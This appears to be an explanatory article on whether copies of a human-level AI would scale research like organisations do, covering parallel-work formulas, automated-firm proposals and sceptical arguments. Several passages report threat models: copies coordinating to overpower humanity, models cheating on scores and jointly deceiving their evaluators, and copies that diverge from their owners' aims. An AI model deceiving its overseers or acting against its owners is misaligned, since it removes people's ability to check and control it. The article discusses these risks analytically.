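# How far human-level AI could scale by copying, compared with research organisations and political parties

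## What it means to scale a mind by copying it

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is software that can do the intellectual work of a capable human. Because it is software, whoever holds it can copy it and run the copies side by side on any sufficiently powerful computers. A laboratory could add a thousand copies if it had about a thousand times the hardware that one copy needs, without having to find, recruit, pay and train a thousand more researchers. Economists, AI researchers and forecasters disagree about how much this would matter. Some expect large populations of copies to speed up science and technology enormously, while others expect them to run into the same diminishing returns as large human organisations.

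Writers define "human-level" AI differently. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first such system will already be superhuman at many tasks, because current models are. The futurist Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, quotes a higher standard from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, who imagines millions of minds that each surpass a Nobel Prize winner across many fields. The definition affects every estimate based on it, since a million median workers would be a very different workforce from a million Nobel laureates.

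### Weights, copies and hardware

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers called weights. During training, computers run the network on huge quantities of text and other data and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve its outputs. The developer does this once per model, and the computation it takes is called training compute. Inference is using the trained network to answer a question or carry out a task. Every use requires some inference compute, and in current systems the weights normally stay fixed while the model runs.

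A model's finished weights are a file. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) imagines a model with 10 trillion one-bit weights and estimates that storing it would take a little over one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Real models use several bits per weight, so their files are larger but still cheap to copy. The expense is in the chips and electricity needed to run each copy.

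Here, a copy means one running instance of a trained model. It has the same weights as the other copies but its own task and memory. An operator can duplicate the memory too, because it is also data. According to Genewein and colleagues, the main advantages of digital over biological intelligence include being able to give a new copy everything an earlier copy has learned on the job, and to pause a copy, store it and restart it later. If one copy spends a month learning its way around a large body of computer code, a thousand others can start with what it learned. Trammell makes the same point about research staff, since new instances can start with identical weights and identical contexts (the context is the text and data available to a model while it works), without years of education or a settling-in period.

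A copy is an agent when it acts in steps with tools, such as a browser or a code editor. Many agents working on one goal form an agent collective, which the press often calls a swarm.

Extra hardware can be used to run more copies of a mind side by side, which is replication, or to make one mind faster, larger or able to think longer, which is expansion. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik gives an example of replication in which a sudden fifty-fold increase in hardware allows fifty human-level AIs to run instead of one. Genewein and colleagues note that running more instances does not make the individual model more intelligent, though the instances might form large organisations of digital workers that are collectively far more capable.

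Expansion takes several forms, which require different resources. A model that thinks longer uses more inference compute on each task. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, gives an extreme example in the interview *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*. A preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wrote as much text as the whole Encyclopaedia Britannica to solve a task that his ten-year-old child could solve in a couple of minutes. A larger model needs more hardware to run and must also be trained separately, so its owner cannot get one just by adding chips.

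Speeding up a mind and copying it can yield the same total amount of thought, but they differ in how much of that thought can build on earlier conclusions. Suppose that one laboratory runs a hundred copies for a day while another runs a single copy at a hundred times the speed. Each gets a hundred days of thinking. The fast copy can build its hundredth day of thought on the previous ninety-nine, while the hundred copies work at the same time and cannot use one another's conclusions until they have been reached. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how human effort scales in AI-assisted work, relies on this distinction. It estimates that a system thinking a hundred times faster than a human researcher could fit a year of step-by-step insight into a few days. It also claims that extra instances would not help with insight at all, which is much more contested.

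### Research organisations and political parties

The forecasting group AI Impacts, in *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, treats groups and institutions as historical examples of intelligences that people built and that routinely outperform individuals. Genewein and colleagues set the bar for superintelligence at a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, a group they compare to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. Whether copies of a human-level AI could reach that bar depends largely on how well the copies can do what members of such an organisation do.

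Research organisations and political parties make useful comparisons because they add people for different reasons. A research organisation adds people to get results, such as a proof, a drug or a faster chip. A political party adds members to gain power, and they supply it with money, candidates, canvassers and votes. A chemist who unknowingly repeats a colleague's experiment adds little, but a canvasser who gives the same speech in the next street may add almost as much as the first. Research organisations are therefore the better guide to how much each further mind contributes to a hard problem, while parties are the better guide to whether a growing body of minds keeps to a common purpose, since a party that divides can lose the advantage of its size.

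Research organisations and political parties both have to recruit, train and coordinate their people. They also have to prevent splits, in which scientists leave to found a rival laboratory or a faction leaves to found a rival party. Both face what economists call an agency problem, the loss that arises when the people who do the work have different goals from the people who direct it. A researcher may prefer the project that helps her career to the one her employer needs, and a local candidate may promise things that the party leadership opposes.

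Copies of an AI have no votes, so the comparison with political parties covers organised effort and loyalty but not voting. More generally, AI Impacts notes that humans have no division between software and hardware, so a fence that confines people may do little to confine a program. People also can't easily be split into separate cognitive modules, which limits how an organisation made of people can be designed.

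### Two formulas for adding workers

In the discussion under *rebooting the singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant proposes a thought experiment about a talented machine-learning researcher named Ava. Given a machine that could duplicate her any number of times, how much research effort would n copies of Ava add up to? Another participant objects that human colleagues bring different ideas, training and backgrounds, while each AI is an identical clone. Economists have a compact way to express where an answer falls. They write the joint rate of output of N workers as

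output rate ∝ N^λ

λ (lambda) is the parallel exponent. Ten thousand workers do 10,000 times the work of one if λ = 1, about 631 times if λ = 0.7, and 100 times if λ = 0.5. Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter because it falls below 1 when workers duplicate one another's efforts or get in one another's way. It could in principle exceed 1, which would mean that workers make one another more productive. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Ord places the agent collectives of one current model between 0.5 and 0.7, roughly where economists place human teams.

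The same exponent determines how many more workers it takes to double output. Naam calculates that it takes four times the workers at λ = 0.5, 32 times at 0.2, and 1,024 times at 0.1. Adding workers to finish a job sooner also increases the total hours worked. At λ = 0.7, ten thousand workers finish a job 631 times faster than one worker would, but they work about sixteen times as many hours in total. At λ = 0.5, the total rises a hundredfold. The extra hours mean more wages for human staff or more inference compute for copies.

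Under a power law of this kind, enough workers can produce any rate of output for any λ above zero. Trammell considers this implausible for research and gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they must identify an improvement, then install it, then test it, and probably repeat these steps several times.

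The second formula deals with steps that have to wait for one another. Let s be the serial share, the part of a task that cannot be divided among workers, measured as a fraction of the time one worker would need for the whole. If the rest divides perfectly among N workers, the task goes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a job would take one worker 1,000 hours and 50 of those hours are serial, the serial share, s, is 5%. Ten workers need the 50 serial hours plus a tenth of the remaining 950, or 145 hours in total. A hundred workers need 59.5 hours. No number of workers can finish the job in less than 50 hours, so the speed-up never exceeds 20-fold. With a serial share of 1%, the limit would be 100-fold.

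The table compares the two formulas. The middle columns show how many perfectly additive workers a group is equivalent to, and the last column shows how many times faster the group finishes a task when 5% of the work must be done serially.

| Workers | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.5 | Speed-up with a 5% serial share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 3.2 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 25 | 10 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 126 | 32 | 19.6 |
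| 10,000 | 10,000 | 631 | 100 | just under 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about 15,800 | 1,000 | 20 (to the nearest whole number) |

The serial share of the work reduces a small group's output less than an exponent of 0.7 or 0.5 would. It limits output far more in very large groups, which cheap copying would make possible. A faster mind partly overcomes this limit because it also finishes the serial thinking sooner, but it can't shorten time spent waiting for something else, such as a chemical reaction.

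### More tasks, faster tasks and harder tasks

People who say a workforce "scales" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The simplest way to use copies is to do more tasks. In an example from AI Impacts, ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one. The appointments do not depend on one another, so λ can come close to 1. According to Trammell, doubling the number of researchers doubles their output only if the work divides into different useful tasks whose results someone can put back together. A manufacturer who doubles every input can at least make the same goods twice and sell both lots. But if two research teams do the same work, the second copy of the paper is worth almost nothing, because anyone can reuse an idea once it exists.

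More workers can also finish the same task sooner. A long book that would take one translator a year may take a team a week, but the result is still one translated book, perhaps a less consistent one. The serial-share formula describes this case.

A group may also solve a task that no member could complete alone, however long they worked. A hospital, for example, treats many more kinds of illness than any one person on its staff can. AI Impacts lists several ways groups do this. Members each do the part they are good at, they reject one another's bad suggestions, and when they average their estimates, their random errors tend to cancel out. Averaging works less well for correlated errors, which several minds make together because they are alike, and copies with the same weights are very much alike.

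Neither formula indicates whether a group can do something harder. An early experiment that AI Impacts describes shows how one result can mix the different meanings. In 1932 Shaw gave reasoning problems and verbal tasks to individuals and to groups of four. The groups did much better on the problems that at least one person or group solved, mostly because they succeeded far more often. Nobody solved the two hardest problems, alone or in a group.

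A team of AI agents usually uses much more computation than a single agent, so if the team scores higher, the cause may be teamwork or simply the extra computation. Researchers can separate the two by giving the single agent and the team the same total computation. If the single agent catches up when it has more time, the team was only faster, but if it never does, the team may have gained a new ability.

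Whether a collective can solve harder problems than one mind, or only solve the same problems faster, also depends on the deadline. A proof that would take one mind three centuries is out of its reach for most practical purposes, so a collective that finds the proof in a month has done something new for anyone waiting for it. Understanding AI applies this to research on AI itself. Agents that run experiments on what makes models smarter do not become smarter by working in large numbers, but the next model may be smarter, and it arrives sooner if many agents work on it.

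## The case that copying makes growth easy

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists duplicability and goal coordination among the advantages of digital minds, meaning that their owner can make exact copies of them and give all the copies the same purpose. Dario Amodei calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

The idea is older than today's models. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences*, a paper on digital minds, cites Robin Hanson's 1994 work on the economics of copying them. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that the idea doesn't depend on AI becoming much cleverer than people. He imagines a system that can do whatever a human can do working remotely from a computer. He estimates that its developer could run hundreds of millions of copies, enough to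 overpower humanity if they worked together against it.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel gives the most detailed picture of copies at work in Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like*. He describes a company in which AIs that can do basically anything a human can do fill every job, including the chief executive's. The argument that he and the others make has five steps:

1. The developer pays for training once.
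2. Every copy arrives fully trained.
3. The operator can copy the best individual or a proven team.
4. Copies can pass on what they learn to the rest.
5. Shared aims reduce agency problems.

Patel is about 25% sure that his picture is roughly right. He could still be fairly confident in each part of it. For example, five independent steps that each have a 76% chance of being right have about a 25% chance of all being right.

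### One training bill, many trained workers

In a 2023 interview with Patel, Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compares AI with Microsoft Windows, which costs almost nothing to copy once it exists. The more copies there are to share the cost of training, the more training is worth paying for. If teaching a model everything about a company's machinery costs $10 million, the cost per copy is $1 million with ten copies and $100 with 100,000. Patel therefore expects firms to give their AIs far deeper expertise than any employee could acquire, such as a doctorate in every relevant field and close knowledge of every system the company uses.

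A new copy also needs no childhood or schooling. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that an operator who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a mature copy of the newest edition. A research institute takes decades to replace one generation of scientists with the next, but one staffed by copies could replace everyone as soon as a better model was ready.

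AI developers already run many copies of a single model. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, roughly estimates that 200,000 instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025, shortly after its release. Each instance had the model's full abilities from the start. The same page warns against equating one instance with one person.

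It is still conjecture that a complete human-level worker will be as easy to multiply. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he cited a Center for AI Safety benchmark of freelance jobs of about ten hours each. AI systems completed about 40% of the jobs acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier. That is strong evidence that individual models are improving quickly, but it doesn't show what a second copy adds. A copy has the same gaps as the original, so running more copies may do little for the remaining 60%.

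Nobody knows what a human-level copy would cost to run. Patel writes that one more top engineer would cost pennies. That could be true of a model that answers quickly, but not of one that must write an encyclopaedia's worth of text to solve each hard problem.

### Copying the best engineer, or the whole team

As a human organisation grows, it usually has to hire people less able than its best. Patel asks what Google could do with a million AI engineers as good as Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two of the most admired engineers to have worked there. He imagines each copy having their skills, judgement and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people find hard to write down. The company could then grow a thousandfold without lowering its average ability.

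Patel also proposes copying entire teams whose members are known to work well together. One of his examples is the "Traitorous Eight", who left a semiconductor laboratory in 1957 to found their own company. A firm could assign copies of such a team to a thousand projects at once.

The largest unit Patel considers copying is the whole firm. He borrows the writer Gwern Branwen's question of why exceptional companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen's answer is that companies consist of people, so they cannot reproduce their culture and may not even preserve it as they age. An automated firm could copy itself, vary the copies and keep those that performed best. Patel considers this ability to evolve the most profound difference between automated firms and human ones.

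Operators can already do some of this, because they can save and restart a team of agents as they can a single copy. They can also run the same team from the same starting point many times to learn whether an early success came from skill or luck, which no employer can do with people.

However, no present model can do everything that Dean can, and nobody can extract his tacit knowledge and put it into a model. A proven team also might not repeat its success on a new problem. For example, a founding team may have succeeded partly because it entered the right market at the right time, and most of its thousand copies would lack that advantage.

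### Passing on what one copy learns

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, learns about his company from reports, dashboards and meetings, so he misses most of what its staff know. Patel imagines replacing him with a central AI, "mega-Sundar", which sends specialised versions of itself into every department and absorbs what they learn. These versions would be distilled, meaning they would be smaller models trained to reproduce part of what the central one can do. They could report back in written summaries, exchange the numerical representations that models use internally, or have their lessons written directly into the central model's weights. Patel expects almost no miscommunication in such a firm.

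Patel connects this with the work of Joseph Henrich, who studies how cultures evolve. Henrich argues that some societies are more innovative than others largely because information moves more freely among their members. Patel adds that larger populations have historically produced more ideas. A firm of copies could have millions of minds and share knowledge among them almost perfectly.

Giving one copy's notes to thousands of others is already easy, but combining what thousands of copies have learned separately is harder. If 10,000 copies each wrote a 500-word daily report, the reports would total five million words a day, about as many as 50 long books. A central copy would have to read them all or rely on a summary that omitted most of their content.

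The developer could instead train the model on what the copies had recorded, though this further training would take money and time. Patel's example is Tesla, whose self-driving software can learn from the driving records of millions of drivers. He also proposes that a central AI could continuously absorb the experience of all its copies without losing anything important, but this remains conjecture.

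Patel himself suggests in a footnote that a firm's AIs may do better to keep communicating in words or similar symbols than to transmit thoughts perfectly, because having to compress a thought forces the sender to work out what matters.

### One purpose for many workers

A human chief executive has to rely on managers who have careers and opinions of their own. Patel suggests replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of one AI executive. The copies would review code, answer customers and negotiate contracts according to a single plan. None would pursue a promotion at the company's expense, so the usual agency problem inside the firm would disappear.

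Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that evolutionary pressures on emulations, which are software reproductions of human brains, would favour groups of related copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. These "superorganisms" would be more capable and better coordinated internally. He thinks they might help solve global coordination problems but might also override human values.

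The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo counts minds by model instead of by copy. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagines that one to five companies each have one to three top AIs and run a million copies of each. In his view, about ten minds would then decide almost everything.

Copies of a present model start with the same dispositions, and an operator can give them all the same instructions. But If Anyone Builds It notes that today's fleets do not all work in harmony, and nobody knows whether copies would keep to one purpose through months of separate work. Cold Takes does not argue that they would. Karnofsky asks readers to assume that the AIs coordinate, then works out what could follow. Specialisation makes that assumption less safe, because Patel's distilled versions would no longer have identical weights.

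Copying may reduce conflict inside a firm but make the firm harder for its owners to control, because copies that agree with one another may still disagree with the owners. In the Hinton Lectures, Christiano argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. If every copy in a firm did this, they would all have the same reason to deceive the people judging their work. Patel expects a worse agency problem between the AIs, which would know everything about the firm, and its shareholders, who would know almost nothing.

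### How copies could produce more copies

An employer can use the money its workers earn to hire more people, but it still has to find them. Copies of a human-level AI could earn money to buy more hardware and immediately run more copies on it. Karnofsky adds that they could also look for ways to run more copies on their existing hardware.

Shulman supports this argument with figures from the history of computing. Over one long period, the computing that a dollar could buy rose about a millionfold, while the labour needed to keep improving it rose 18-fold. A millionfold rise is about 20 doublings, so each doubling required on average about 16% more labour. When people do the research, their employers have to recruit that extra labour. If AIs did it, twice as much computing could run twice as many researchers. That increase would be much larger than the 16% required, so the next doubling could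 come sooner.

The 18-fold figure counts the labour put in, so it already includes whatever people lost by duplicating one another's work. It applies to AI only if copies lose no more to duplication than people did. Humans made those improvements over several decades, at about 35% a year according to a figure Patel quotes. A workforce that doubled every few months might lose much more to duplication and waiting.

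Shulman considers software improvements more important at first, because better AI software could run on every suitable chip already in use, while a better chip design benefits only the chips made afterwards. He also expects the feedback to begin before AI matches humans at everything, perhaps when it raises researchers' productivity by 50% or 100%. Once human-level AIs are working around the clock on tens of millions of chips, he thinks the effective research workforce could grow from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions. But he cautions that any other input the research needs will eventually become the bottleneck.

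Christiano believes this process may be close. He expects automation to bring "rapid increases in the quality and quantity of labor applied to AI R&D", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. Infobae reports that he put the chance of a sustained acceleration at about two-thirds, up from a half two months earlier, but described the data behind the estimate as low-confidence.

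His forecast depends on AIs being smarter than humans as well as more numerous. In the first lecture, according to Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026), he described AI as "a second species which vastly outnumbers and outsmarts humans". Even if he is right about the pace, copies of an AI that is only human-level might not achieve it by numbers alone.

### Why automated firms might become very large

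Patel draws on the economist Ronald Coase to explain how far such a firm might expand. Buying something on the market has transaction costs, such as finding a supplier, agreeing a price and checking the work. Companies exist partly because it would be wasteful to rehire the staff and rent a new office every morning. But organising work inside a company is costly too, and usually becomes harder as the company grows. In Coase's theory, a firm expands as long as organising one more activity internally costs less than buying it from outside.

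Suppose a manufacturer can buy legal work for $100,000 a year, including the cost of choosing and supervising the law firm. Doing the work internally would cost $120,000, so the manufacturer buys it. If AI copies reduced the internal cost to $60,000, the manufacturer would bring the work in-house. Patel expects this to happen across the economy. Five hundred years ago it was practically impossible to coordinate office work among thousands of people, but messaging systems and personnel databases have since allowed firms to become much larger. Communication between exact copies could reduce internal costs by far more than those tools did.

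The argument requires the cost of doing work inside a firm to fall further than the cost of buying it from other firms. AIs in separate firms could also make it cheaper to find suppliers, negotiate contracts and check deliveries. If the law firm's price fell to $50,000, the manufacturer would keep buying its services. Working internally would have the greatest advantage where cooperation requires sharing secrets, because copies inside one firm, unlike rival firms, can share everything. Patel expects secrets and data to become more valuable once anyone can copy labour. In his example, General Motors might create the equivalent of Tesla's engineers but would still lack Tesla's self-driving model and driving data.

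Following Branwen, Patel argues that planning inside a firm needs an outside measure of success, so he does not conclude that one firm must take over the economy. He compares this measure to a loss function, the score that measures how far a machine-learning system is from its goal. In a market economy, profits and losses provide this measure. A carmaker that produces its own batteries can compare them with those of other manufacturers. If it made every battery in the world, its managers would have no rival's price or quality to compare with their own, and if the managers were all copies of one mind, they might all make the same mistake.

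Patel writes that internal planning may be more efficient than competition in the short run, but that firms risk losing touch with the market if they grow too large. He expects better AI to raise the size at which this happens, with the market still providing the outside test. Adding copies does not replace the outside tests that research organisations get from experiments and political parties get from elections.

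### Who would manage hundreds of millions of workers?

Even if a developer could run hundreds of millions of copies, it might not know what to do with them. A bank manager who suddenly received a million new staff would have to write job descriptions, create departments and appoint supervisors before most of them could do anything useful. A million AIs that each watch a different security camera need little coordination, but a thousand analysts working for the same clients have to do things in the right order, avoid repeating one another's work and give consistent advice. No human organisation has absorbed hundreds of millions of such workers, let alone within a year.

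Copies could also work as managers. If every manager supervised ten others, a workforce of 100 million would need about 11 million managers, arranged in eight layers. No company could recruit 11 million good human managers, but a developer could run that many more copies with about 11% more hardware. Patel also argues that an AI chief executive could oversee far more than a human one, because more chips would let it pay attention to more things. Developers would probably have time to learn how to manage so many copies, since businesses are likely to use large numbers of less capable agents first.

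This reply assumes that a model good enough to do the work is also good at deciding what work others should do, which is a different skill. A model could match the median human on most tasks and still be a poor manager, and a developer who filled all 11 million posts with it would repeat its weaknesses throughout the organisation.

The reply also assumes that information can pass through the hierarchy without losing what matters. If each of the 100 million workers writes one page and every manager condenses ten pages into one, the chief executive receives ten pages instead of 100 million. Patel's central AI might avoid this by directly absorbing what its copies know, but that is among the most speculative parts of his account. Finally, somebody has to find hundreds of millions of useful tasks that copies can do at the same time, and adding managers will not create them if most of the work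 has to wait for earlier results.

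## The case that copies meet the limits of human organisations

Sceptics accept that a developer could copy a human-level AI, but they doubt that copying it would speed up research as much as Patel, Shulman and Karnofsky expect. Earlier, they argued that one human-level mind, or even fifty, would be a small addition to the people already doing research. More recently, they have argued that diminishing returns could make even millions of copies disappointing.

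### A few new minds among billions of people

Tomasik, who wrote most of his essay in 2014, was responding to Bostrom's suggestion that funding for hardware might multiply once an AI reached the human level. He thinks an all-out arms race might raise funding tenfold, or perhaps fiftyfold, which is why he uses the example of fifty AIs in place of one. Fifty is about the number of staff in a university department, and Tomasik expects far more than 10,000 people to be developing AI by then. He also thinks much of the extra money would come earlier, because companies and armed forces would invest heavily in an AI that was almost as capable as a human.

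His figure of fifty assumes that the first human-level AI will need all its developer's hardware, which seems unlikely given how many copies of present models can run at once. One rough estimate is that GPT-5's developer could run 200,000 copies of it in 2025. If the developer of the first human-level AI could run as many, fifty times the hardware would let it run ten million.

According to Tomasik's summary, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argues that a lone AI trying to become a world power by improving itself would have to outpace the whole economy, with its seven billion people, natural resources and machinery. Hall argues that the AI would do better to specialise and sell its services, as most ambitious people do.

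Hall gives the calculation behind this in Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009). He estimates that about 30,000 Americans work in fields related to cognitive science, and assumes that together they improve AI at the pace of Moore's Law, the exponential growth of computing power. Each therefore contributes an improvement of roughly 0.002% a year. On this estimate, an AI with the abilities of one researcher would improve itself at the same rate. Hall concludes that it would do better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year.

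The AI could not catch up by practising either. It might become better at designing chips, but so would Intel, and buying Intel's chips would remain the better deal. Hall's main estimate is that an AI could reinvest only about 10% of its resources in itself, because it would have to earn a living. The essay *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?* discusses this estimate and finds many of Hall's points unconvincing, but broadly agrees with his conclusions. Investors might well pay for an AI's research for years before it made any profit. However, Hall says his conclusion would hold even if the AI reinvested everything and the world needed only 1% as many researchers to keep up the same pace. Each researcher would still contribute only about 0.2% a year.

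A reader commenting on the AI Impacts page proposes a similar threshold. The reader argues that an AI would probably have to match a large scientific institute before it could improve itself, because one human's abilities would not be enough. To really change human life, the reader adds, it might have to work 10 to 100 times faster than all of human science did over the past century. The reader gives no calculation for these figures.

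### Rivals can copy too

Tomasik adds that any wealthy and technically advanced group not too far behind the first developer could also multiply its researchers. Diminishing returns would help such a group. With four times as much hardware as its rival, the leader could run four times as many copies of an equally good model, but if λ is 0.5, it would do only twice as much research.

This makes it less likely that one project would get far ahead of all the others, but it does not slow research as a whole. If five companies each ran ten million copies, science might advance faster than if only one did. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that a single developer could take over than to doubt that progress would be rapid.

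### Why ten thousand copies may not fit one problem

Tomasik points out that human engineering projects show diminishing returns as they add workers, whereas forecasters often assume that an AI's output rises in proportion to the number of machines it runs on. Computers might divide work better than people because they are more uniform and communicate faster, but he expects them to spend some effort on coordination, and some tasks cannot be divided.

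In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert sets out three conditions for AI to improve itself at an ever faster pace: models must be able to keep building better models, each generation must bring a larger improvement than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three. The more agents and computing power a laboratory applies to a problem, the more repetition and waste it gets. Lambert calls the result "lossy self-improvement" and expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

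One obstacle is that agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. A model that makes fewer errors on a standard test is not always more useful. A smaller obstacle, in Lambert's view, is that people in each company decide which projects get chips.

Lambert thinks the biggest problem is that it is hard to use many agents in parallel. A researcher who starts using three or four agents gains a lot, and some researchers can make good use of thirty or forty. But few people could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day, and Lambert expects AI managers to have the same difficulty soon. He thinks it would be nearly impossible to direct 10,000 AI workers in a data centre at one problem.

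The copies' similarity makes this worse. If each of a thousand copies has a 90% chance of trying the same approach first, about 900 will start with it. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. But he expects that developers will eventually make teams of AIs more varied than human teams, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains.

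A reader of Interconnects asks Lambert whether this friction is permanent or temporary. Part of it depends on human supervisors, and that part would ease if models became good at choosing tasks for one another. Trammell treats the means of dividing, coordinating and recombining work as a technology, which he calls "parallelization technology". Software that coordinates a team of agents is one example. A research project's speed is limited by its supply of researchers or its ability to use them at the same time, whichever is scarcer.

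Trammell works out what this implies once AI does all the research on AI:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual forecasts of explosive growth still hold.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes but takes longer to do so.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

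He thinks replacing human researchers with machines could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. Nobody has measured how quickly the limit would rise after that.

Engineers have already raised this limit a long way for some kinds of computing. A commenter on *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, a forum post that treats organisations as intelligences, claims that all distributed computer systems suffer from diminishing returns. Another replies that in a well-designed system of n machines, total communication need only grow in proportion to n log n. Going from a thousand machines to a million would then only double the communication per machine. Search engines come close to this because they can split their data into pieces that machines process separately. Other problems are much harder to split, as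 the second commenter acknowledges, and many research problems may be among them.

### The ladder of returns

In October 2026 Naam made the most quantitative version of the sceptical case. He accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster, but argues that they do much less to help a team solve harder problems. He arranges the possibilities on a ladder to show how much depends on the rate of diminishing returns.

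Super-linear returns, where doubling the number of agents more than doubles their output, rank highest. Linear returns come next, followed by power laws with an exponent λ below 1. Under a power law, a developer must multiply the number of agents by 2^(1/λ) to double output. The table lists the resulting figures alongside the output of very large teams.

| Parallel exponent (λ) | Increase in agents needed to double output | Output of a million agents, compared with one | Output of a billion agents, compared with one |
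|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1,000,000 times | 1,000,000,000 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 1,000 times | about 31,600 times |
| 0.2 | 32 times | about 16 times | about 63 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | about 4 times | about 8 times |

Logarithmic returns are lower still. Each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount, such as five points on a test, so a million agents would score 30 points more than one agent, and a billion would score 45 more. Returns are lowest when each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. If the first added five points and each later one added half as much as the last, no number of agents could gain more than ten points.

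Naam thinks the best evidence, from a few experiments with agent teams, indicates that gains on harder problems grow logarithmically with the number of agents, or more slowly. If so, the loop in which AIs improve the software that runs them could not keep accelerating. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes ten units of research and each later doubling takes 15% more. Every doubling lets the same chips run twice as many agents. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of the agents adds the same amount of research, say ten units a month, so they do ten units a month at first, then 20, then 30. The first doubling of efficiency takes a month and the seventh only ten days, but the thirtieth takes almost two months. If each doubling of the agents added only one unit a month, progress would slow from the start.

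Logarithmic returns are therefore compatible with a period of very fast progress, though not with endless acceleration. They are also hard to infer from test scores. A team that already gets 90% of the answers right can gain at most ten more points, however many agents it adds, and a few points may matter a great deal if they come from problems nobody could solve before.

The models Naam disputes make much more optimistic assumptions. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that developers could soon run orders of magnitude more automated AI researchers than there are leading human ones. Naam notes that in their illustrative model, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. He also cites a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues in which doubling effective research labour makes software improve 2.6 times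 as fast, equivalent to a λ of about 1.4. Neither figure comes from measurements of large teams of agents. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly that predictions of runaway self-improvement rest on growth assumptions their supporters have not justified.

Naam's own forecast also goes well beyond the data. He compares returns at 100 agents, then extrapolates the curves to a billion, a ten-million-fold increase. He acknowledges that there are fewer experiments than he would like and that better methods could change the result. In an earlier post, *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, he estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, but added that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

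Other evidence is just as hard to interpret. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and conclude that new ideas are probably getting harder to find. But METR, which measures AI capabilities, guesses that AI is responsible for most, perhaps 80%, of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. That guess relies on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own measure of capability, and it does not separate the effect of more copies from that of better models.

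### Do copies scale poorly, or is one just not enough?

Hall's accountant example shows only that a single human-level AI would make a poor research laboratory, and his own example of many copies suggests that they would not. In the Foresight Institute essay, he imagines 30,000 researchers who create an AI that can do their work, resign in favour of 30,000 copies of it, and use their salaries to rent the computers. As computing becomes cheaper and the copies improve their own software, the workforce more than triples every year, so that after a decade the same money buys the equivalent of about five billion human researchers.

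Hall considers this an upper limit because technologies tend to stop growing exponentially, the slowest-improving component holds back the others, and a whole field would not really resign. He also counts human equivalents as if λ were 1. At λ = 0.5, five billion of them would do about 400 times as much research as the original 30,000, which is still an enormous increase but far less than the roughly 170,000-fold increase at λ = 1. Reaching five billion would also probably take longer than a decade, because slower research would slow improvements in software.

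Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, sees no upper limit on what the scientific community as a whole can learn, even though individual scientists have limited memories, grow old and die. He argues that anyone who can build a machine with human-level intelligence can also build one that emulates the scientific community. But he wonders whether speeding up an AI of average human intelligence would only get a lot of work done, while speeding up one as able as a research scientist would lead to exponential improvement. If so, millions of copies of a median human might never do what copies of a good scientist could.

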